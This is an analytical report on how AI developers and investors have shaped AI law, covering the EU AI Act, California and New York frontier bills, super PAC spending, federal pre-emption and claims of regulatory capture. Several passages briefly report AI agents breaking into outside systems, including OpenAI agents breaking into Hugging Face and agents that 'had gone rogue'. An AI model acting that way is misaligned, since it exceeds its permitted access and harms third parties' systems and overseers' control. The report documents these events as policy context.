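Governments could also pay for consumer groups, trade unions and independent researchers to take part in making rules. Companies can afford to send specialists to every meeting, including the early ones where officials decide what a bill will be about. One interviewee thought this stage might be the most important. A small charity may not hear about the bill until later, when it can do little more than suggest changes to the wording.

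Wei and colleagues worry that wider participation could slow policy down while AI develops quickly. A government that funds outside groups might also prefer those that rarely criticise it, and a private donor might prefer those that share its views. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and activists can bend regulation towards their own interests too. Funding several groups that disagree with one another, for fixed terms that officials cannot cut short after a hostile comment, would reduce this danger, though meetings would take longer.

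## How companies have shaped binding AI laws

Public information reveals at least part of how companies influenced the EU's AI Act, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and federal attempts to override such state laws.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. Software that sorted job applicants would count as high-risk, and its provider would have heavy duties. The provider of a general-purpose model would not have those duties merely because people could use the model for many things. By 2022 some governments and members of the European Parliament wanted the law to cover these models too. Developers preferred to place the duties on whoever used a model for something risky. OpenAI argued this in a paper it gave to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME published in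 June 2023. The company wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, as OpenAI had wanted. But it introduced a new requirement for every foundation model provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In May, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

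European companies pushed harder that autumn. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany feared the duties would keep them from catching up with American rivals. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, advocated for the company. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first.

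The three governments lost the main argument, because the agreement that negotiators reached in December kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, though it narrowed them. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk, while the Parliament would have required this of all providers. Mistral's models probably fell below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations at the time, so the company gained from the compromise even though it had wanted no binding rules.

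Lobbying is a plausible cause of the narrowing, but France had its own reasons to want a national champion in AI, and President Emmanuel Macron might have defended Mistral without being asked. Sorting models by size also addresses a fair objection to the Parliament's text, which would have given a small developer much the same duties as OpenAI. Letters between Mistral and French officials from the weeks before the November proposal would help distinguish these explanations.

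### The fight over the code of practice

The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which gave companies a second chance to influence the rules. They could comment on drafts, as hundreds of others did, but they could also refuse to sign, and a code that no major developer accepted would have embarrassed the Commission. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements unworkable, and Meta eventually refused to sign. That April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, complained that developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak.

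One change between drafts supports the campaigners' complaint. In late 2024, large-scale discrimination was on the list of systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. The March 2025 draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The shorter compulsory list meant less work for developers, but the chairs could also have reasoned that the Act already deals with discrimination in its rules for systems used in hiring and lending. The campaigners showed that companies had better access, but that alone does not prove capture.

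Companies did not get everything they wanted from the code, which still asks for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. In early July 2025, Mistral and more than 40 other European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. By then, Mistral had announced that it would sign the code. Google signed too, but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe.

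### California's veto and the bill that followed

A letter from Anthropic led to changes in a California bill, SB 1047. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company objected to creating a state agency for frontier models and to letting the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred.

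In August the legislature removed the proposed agency from the bill and largely limited penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. There is little doubt that industry objections prompted these changes, since Wiener said publicly that the amendments addressed core concerns raised by Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

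OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the amended bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with such risks. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company xAI. The companies were also divided internally. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were among the signatories of a letter urging Newsom to lead on AI regulation, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*.

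Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This cannot have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and exempts developers with lower revenue from its main duty. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 could have made a company liable for failing to take reasonable care, whereas SB 53 mainly requires it to publish a framework and follow it.

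The companies' opposition is consistent with that difference, but eight California Democrats in Congress also urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it. Some critics feared the bill would harm university research and open models, which anybody can download. California also depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry, so Newsom had reason to worry about driving companies away even if none had contacted him.

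After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly opposed the bill and had founded an AI company. The group's June 2025 report recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those recommendations. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or made a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a much narrower concession, which lets developers meet California's duty to report incidents by following a federal rule, but only if the state accepts that rule as equivalent.

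Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. According to WIRED, much of Silicon Valley fought the transparency requirements in California and New York, arguing that they would stifle the AI boom. Anthropic now considers those requirements insufficient for the most powerful systems and is lobbying states for tougher ones.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several state bills and finds that the strictest failed, while modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies may have blocked the stricter bills, or legislators may have chosen duties that the leading developers had already accepted, expecting those to pass. Either way, the companies' own practice limited what the law required, but only the first explanation fits the usual meaning of regulatory capture.

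### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No American state had such a ban. Trade groups and investors objected to the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul spent the rest of the year negotiating with Bores and Gounardes.

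Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten Act drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original ones, and defines large developers by their revenue instead of their spending on computation. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and adds an oversight office.

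These changes helped the companies, particularly the removal of the ban, the only part of the bill that could have made it illegal to release a model because it was dangerous. Hochul, however, justified the rewrite by presenting the agreement as a common benchmark for two of the country's leading technology states. President Trump had also signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week earlier, so matching a law already in force in California may have seemed safer than defending a unique one in court. If Hochul's office published the drafts it exchanged with the bill's authors, outsiders could see whether the ban was removed at the industry's request or to match California's law.

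### The primary in Manhattan

Bores then ran for Congress, and his race became the most expensive contest between two groups of AI donors. Both groups work through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but are barred from giving money to candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that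 the money isn't used for elections. This condition is hard to make fully effective, because Anthropic's money may free other donors' money for campaigning.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June 2026. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. That totals about $23 million, but Sledge counts $21.3 million from both networks in Federal Election Commission records.

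The reports agree that roughly $8 million was spent against Bores, so the gap of about $1.8 million probably comes from the figures for Public First's side. If Sledge's total and the $8.1 million are both right, the official records show about $13.2 million spent to support him. The higher figure may be rounded or may include costs that the records classify differently. With either total, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than half, and he still lost.

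Leading the Future removed a candidate it disliked, but his defeat was not a clear vote against regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted safeguards.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

NDTV Profit gives each network's record in the 2026 elections.

| Network | Reported spending | Congressional candidates backed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |
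| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 (59%) |

Two races were still undecided when the report appeared.

These totals add up to at least $117 million, far more than the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan cites from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker of technology money. The tracker covers only congressional seats, but a network's budget can also pay for staff or state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. This probably explains some of the difference, though neither network has published a breakdown that would show whether it does.

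Leading the Future's record of 41 wins among the 48 candidates it backed is weak evidence of its influence, because many of them were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. A group with no effect on votes could have the same record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a group backed 36 candidates with a 97% chance of winning and 12 with an even chance. It could expect about 35 wins from the first set and six from the second, or 41 in total.

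Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing similar races with and without it. This is difficult because donors choose candidates for reasons that also affect their chances of winning. A group can seem more powerful than it is if it backs only likely winners, or less powerful if it takes on hard races.

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future did take a large risk in South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

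Winning candidates may not support their donors' policies. After Leading the Future's spending in Florida, Donalds backed state AI regulation, which the donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its money, called for federal guardrails. Public First had more direct success with Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws and will enter the House.

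Election money can influence legislators without deciding any race. A state politician who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that effect won't show up in election results. But legislators also pay attention to polls, and an NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, thinks members of Congress will fear those voters more than the industry's money.

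The campaign against Bores also caused trouble for its donors. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Lobbying in Washington

Besides spending on elections, companies spend on lobbying, which federal law requires lobbyists to report every quarter. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24.4 million for 2024, nearly 14 times as much as OpenAI, but that total also covers lobbying on privacy, competition, children's safety and many other issues.

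The reports list the subjects and bills that lobbyists discussed, but not how much was spent on each or what changes a company wanted to particular clauses. They also exclude lobbying of state governments, so they do not cover the campaigns in California and New York. Leading the Future spent more than four times as much against Bores as OpenAI had reported spending on federal lobbying in a whole year.

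### The campaign against state laws

The companies' most ambitious request was for Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to support pre-emption of state laws, which it said risked "bogging down innovation" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, 2025). In exchange the company offered a voluntary arrangement, which Fortune (2025) describes as a single "front door" to the federal government that would coordinate expertise without setting rules. If Congress had agreed, states would have lost power over AI, and no binding federal rules would have replaced their laws.

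In May 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in The New York Times, calling it far too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

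The Senate disliked the idea less than the margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, had tried to save it with a shorter version that exempted laws on matters such as children's safety. When that deal collapsed, he joined nearly every other senator in voting to remove the moratorium. Still, the companies failed to get their clause through even though the majority in Congress was friendly to them. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

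President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has raised this objection to each of the administration's attempts to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order uses litigation and the threat of losing grants to make it expensive for states to keep their laws.

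Colorado was an early target. In April 2026 xAI sued the state over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, and the Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Jung counts this as the task force's first victory. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, before any court had ruled on the original's validity. xAI got most of what it wanted. But Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it, so the lawsuit may have sped up changes that would have happened anyway.

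In February 2026, the White House sent the Utah senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans from large developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the letter. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. The article does not show that a company asked for the letter.

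### From a moratorium to a federal floor

Congress returned to the question of displacing state laws in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The next month they turned its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. Each version would displace fewer state laws than the one before.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long |
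|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | The clause gives no end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Bill text not yet released |

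The June draft offered stronger federal duties in exchange for pre-empting state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that the largest developers would have needed outside audits twice a year. Safety groups still objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, also opposed it, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

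Companies again disagreed. Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The company also wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models.

In July the bill's authors narrowed the pre-emption clause after seven weeks of comments, but it still targeted frontier safety laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. Some safety advocates accepted this because the federal duties were stronger. In a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, liked the bill but wanted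 to make sure state laws would not lapse before their federal replacements were ready.

Some provisions would favour developers. Under the bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), officials could raise but not lower the computation, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies have duties. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

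The FRONTIER Act would also protect developers from sudden government orders, such as the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer would have a right to a hearing, and the federal government could impose such restrictions only through this process. These limits would clearly benefit companies, but they may also benefit the public. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised the use of older powers against developers without due process.

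On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor, which would displace only weaker state laws and let states such as California and New York keep stronger protections. This was a defeat for companies that wanted one rule, but any of four developments could have led her to propose it without a company's help. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that progressives in Massachusetts had been pressing her since the summer. Her party had just won both chambers of Congress and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. Safety groups had advertised against pre-emption in her state, and AI agents had broken into outside systems in the meantime.

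The companies and their allies can still stop the bill. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster on most legislation. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Regulation needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president, so its opponents have to block it at only one of these stages.

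### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 it asked for pre-emption in exchange for voluntary cooperation. On 9 September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists the company's requests, including incident reports and a compulsory pre-release test of whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also backed four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them that week.

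OpenAI's methods have changed more than its aim of a single national standard. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that Lehane calls his approach "reverse federalism". If Congress will not act, OpenAI encourages states to pass matching laws, which it argues could add up to a national standard in practice. This gives the company a reason to support a state law that resembles California's and to resist one that goes much further.

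OpenAI's new position may also be sincere. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the announcement to agents that had gone rogue. After seeing its own controls fail, the company may want both stricter rules and a role in writing them before somebody else does. The specific rules it supports in the new Congress will be better evidence of its motives than the announcement.

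### One national rule or fifty

The industry's main argument for pre-emption is that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate in December 2026 that conflicting requirements burden smaller businesses most and could make some services leave a state. He gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

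The association also estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

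Fiefia replied at the same debate that states act because Congress has not, and that they can try different rules before the country adopts one. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government but keep state power over matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

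The industry's argument for federal action on frontier safety is weaker than the number of state bills suggests. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and the legislatures of New York and Illinois copied much of California's. A developer could meet most of the requirements in all three by writing one detailed framework and reporting every incident within the shortest deadline. Schruers's age-verification example is a better reason for federal action, because a company may be unable to obey every state's age-verification rules by following the strictest one. But age verification concerns consumer services, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave to the states.

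The companies' argument is stronger when it concerns future state laws. Fifty legislatures could define a model, an incident or an adequate audit differently, and nobody can comply with definitions that do not exist yet. A federal floor would not prevent these differences, since states could still add requirements above it.

A floor would also create a new dispute over which state laws are more protective. Suppose the federal law requires an incident report within 15 days and sets a penalty of $1 million a day, while a state requires the report within 72 hours but caps the penalty at $1 million in total. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, a company could argue that the state's law is less protective and should be preempted entirely. If they compared each requirement separately, the company might have to meet the state's deadline and face the federal penalty. Trahan's office has not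 yet published the wording that would determine which comparison courts use.

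## Whether large developers seek regulation to shut out rivals

By the end of 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules for frontier AI, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous releases. Both companies would have to obey such rules, but critics suspect that the rules would cost the largest developers little and keep smaller ones out of the market.

### The argument and the people who make it

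The argument has four premises:

1. Complying with safety rules has large fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size.
2. These costs weigh more heavily on small firms and on developers of open models.
3. Large developers know this.
4. They ask for regulation partly for that reason.

The most powerful supporter of this view is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. At Georgetown University on 15 September 2026, he said of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law, "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for such an exemption. He offered no evidence of what any company intended. He was already sceptical of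 AI regulation, and had called the EU's AI Act "a recipe for killing innovation" in Senate testimony (*FTC oversight hearing*, 2026).

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has made the charge more directly. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he warned that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and that models would wait in line for approval.

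The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a milder version of the argument. It borrows a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists support bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers gain because their legal competitors have to close for the day. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, but expects the resulting rules to favour large companies anyway. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, argues that Amodei plays both roles.

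### A $10 million bill

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year for staff, tests, audits and legal advice. The second column of figures uses a real contract. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

| Annual revenue | Share taken by a $10 million bill | Share taken by a $200 million bill |
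|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 2% | 40% |
| $100 million | 10% | 200% |

The smallest company pays 10% of its revenue, 500 times the largest company's share of 0.02%. The expense could use up the smallest company's whole profit but would barely affect the largest company's.

The example exaggerates the gap, because not all compliance costs are fixed. A company with more models and customers has more to test and monitor. If only $2 million of the largest company's bill were fixed and the rest rose in proportion to revenue, the company with $100 million in revenue would pay about 2% of its revenue instead of 10%. That is still 100 times the largest company's share. A small developer also would not need anything like Anthropic's contract with Accenture, which Anthropic entered voluntarily.

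Large developers know about this effect. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI was arguing for fewer state rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress the burden. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, made the same claim about antitrust rules in a submission to federal agencies (a16z (2026)). The first and third premises are therefore fairly safe. Whether small firms bear the burden depends on which companies a law covers.

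### Most small firms are exempt

California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the company with $100 million in revenue would not have to pay for one. Any lighter duties that still applied to it should cost far less than $10 million.

Other proposals set similar thresholds. Utah's failed bill used 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million, and the federal FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast. In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a stricter bill that would let the government block unsafe models. It would apply only to the most advanced models, and the American companies with such models are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Senate AI bill would let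 Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The companies accused of seeking barriers have asked for these exemptions. Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Lehane, writing for OpenAI, said frontier rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would probably ask for low thresholds or none. The simplest version of the argument, that large developers use safety law to crush start-ups, therefore fits the existing laws poorly.

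### Where the cost argument still works

A company whose revenue grows from $495 million to $505 million crosses California's $500 million threshold. If the required framework and related duties cost $10 million, they would use up all of the extra revenue. Companies just above the threshold are also the most likely to challenge the leaders in a few years. Legislators could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

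Thresholds can also catch more companies over time. Legislators could lower them after the large developers have adjusted, though the FRONTIER Act would not let officials do so on their own. Even an unchanged computing threshold can catch smaller companies as chips improve, because 10^26 operations become cheaper and more companies can afford them. In August 2026 Ferguson observed that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). A law that also has a revenue test protects small companies better than one that counts only computation.

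Developers of open models may be unable to meet some regulatory duties, however much they spend. They can write a safety framework and test a model before release, but once people have downloaded it, the developer cannot monitor its use, repair its safeguards or take it back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety standards. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can reverse a release within hours. Because the release of an open model cannot be reversed, regulators would probably demand much stronger proof of safety from its developer beforehand.

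Anthropic keeps its models closed, so it would gain if rules on open models removed free substitutes. By July 2026, 77 companies, investors and foundations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter defending open models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models*). BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* describes Anthropic as the one major exception. Amodei agreed with the letter that open models strengthen competition, and he says he wants rules that leave room for them while addressing their particular risks. Those risks are real, and if an open model can help somebody build a biological weapon, the fact that nobody can withdraw it is a reason for caution, regardless of who profits.

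### OpenAI's changing requests

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, and critics have cited his testimony ever since. But at the same hearing Altman warned against burdens that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not.

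OpenAI has been inconsistent in supporting rules that could shut out rivals. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have put heavy duties on anyone building a frontier model. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory federal tests for the most capable models, but argued that regulators should not decide whether companies could deploy them (CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026)). Under that plan every frontier developer would pay for the tests, but the government could not block OpenAI's releases.

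OpenAI began asking for stricter regulation after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to secure them better throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argued that imposing these costs on newer companies could create a "moat" around established ones, though he thought the protections might be necessary.

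When OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, The Next Web pointed out that a well-resourced laboratory already did everything on OpenAI's list. A large company could easily meet such a "compliance floor", while a smaller one would have to build a department to do so. This is the strongest evidence for a strategic motive, because a company gains most from a rule when it has already paid to comply. However, a company that sincerely believed in a safeguard would also adopt it first and then ask others to follow, and OpenAI had just seen the consequences of not having one.

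OpenAI's record suggests that it prefers rules that fit its existing practice and leave the final decision to the company. This preference is self-interested, but OpenAI may be trying to avoid stricter rules more than to exclude competitors.

### Anthropic's calls for oversight and a slower pace

Amodei has asked for regulation more consistently. He recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under this system, which he compared to aircraft safety, the government could keep a dangerous model off the market. But even Anthropic has changed its position on some rules. In 2024 it objected to a new state agency for frontier models. Amodei says the risks were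 then too unclear for anyone to write good binding rules.

A government power to block AI models could hurt Anthropic more than almost any other developer, because Anthropic builds some of the most capable models. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model. A company that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to request a power that could take its own main product off the market, though it might if it expected to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

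Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for frontier developers to slow down together. Because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, he wrote, the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied that a small group of companies must not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing law already allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks. Lehane also thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without a waiver. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

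If only the leading companies agreed to slow down, those behind them could catch up, so the agreement would not work like a barrier to entry. The leaders could still gain by spending less on their race against one another. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. To tell a safety agreement from a cartel, an outsider would need to know whether the companies used the time for safety work and whether the agreement covered only dangerous models or also prices and ordinary products.

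On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Only Anthropic can confirm this, but a real delay would be costly, and competitors didn't have to delay their own training. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so if the delay cost 1% of six weeks' revenue, Anthropic would lose about $75 million.

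Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, suggests that people with personal or financial ties to Anthropic would fill the new posts for auditors and evaluators. A legislature could answer this objection by barring such ties and letting a public body choose the auditors. If Anthropic opposed those conditions, the suspicion would be much stronger.

### Large companies and investors on the other side

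Meta opposed SB 1047, as Google and OpenAI did, and refused to sign the EU's code of practice. It should have favoured such rules if they mainly protected large developers from small ones. Meta had the money to comply, but it had released many of its models openly, and rules for frontier AI could threaten that approach. The largest companies have different interests, and no single strategy explains what they all did.

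Venture investors, who often speak for small companies, have been among the strongest opponents of safety laws. Their opposition is some evidence that start-ups fear the costs. But most start-ups fall well below the laws' thresholds, and Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI. Investors may oppose a rule because it would hurt competition or because it would reduce the value of a large company they partly own. Their motives deserve the same scrutiny that critics give Anthropic's motives for wanting a law.

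### The accord as a draft of later law

The White House accord says that its four layers of control may later become law. The newsletter AI Central argues that the six signatories have therefore written the rules and shown that they comply before the rules take effect. It adds that other developers would then have to pay for structures that the signatories already have.

Regulation could shut out smaller rivals if Congress copied the accord without a size limit. A company with ten employees may have no independent directors to form a board committee, and it would be unreasonable to require it to have a separate internal team to check its monitoring. The minimum standards that the signatories are due to adopt could have more influence than the accord, because they will contain the details a legislator might copy.

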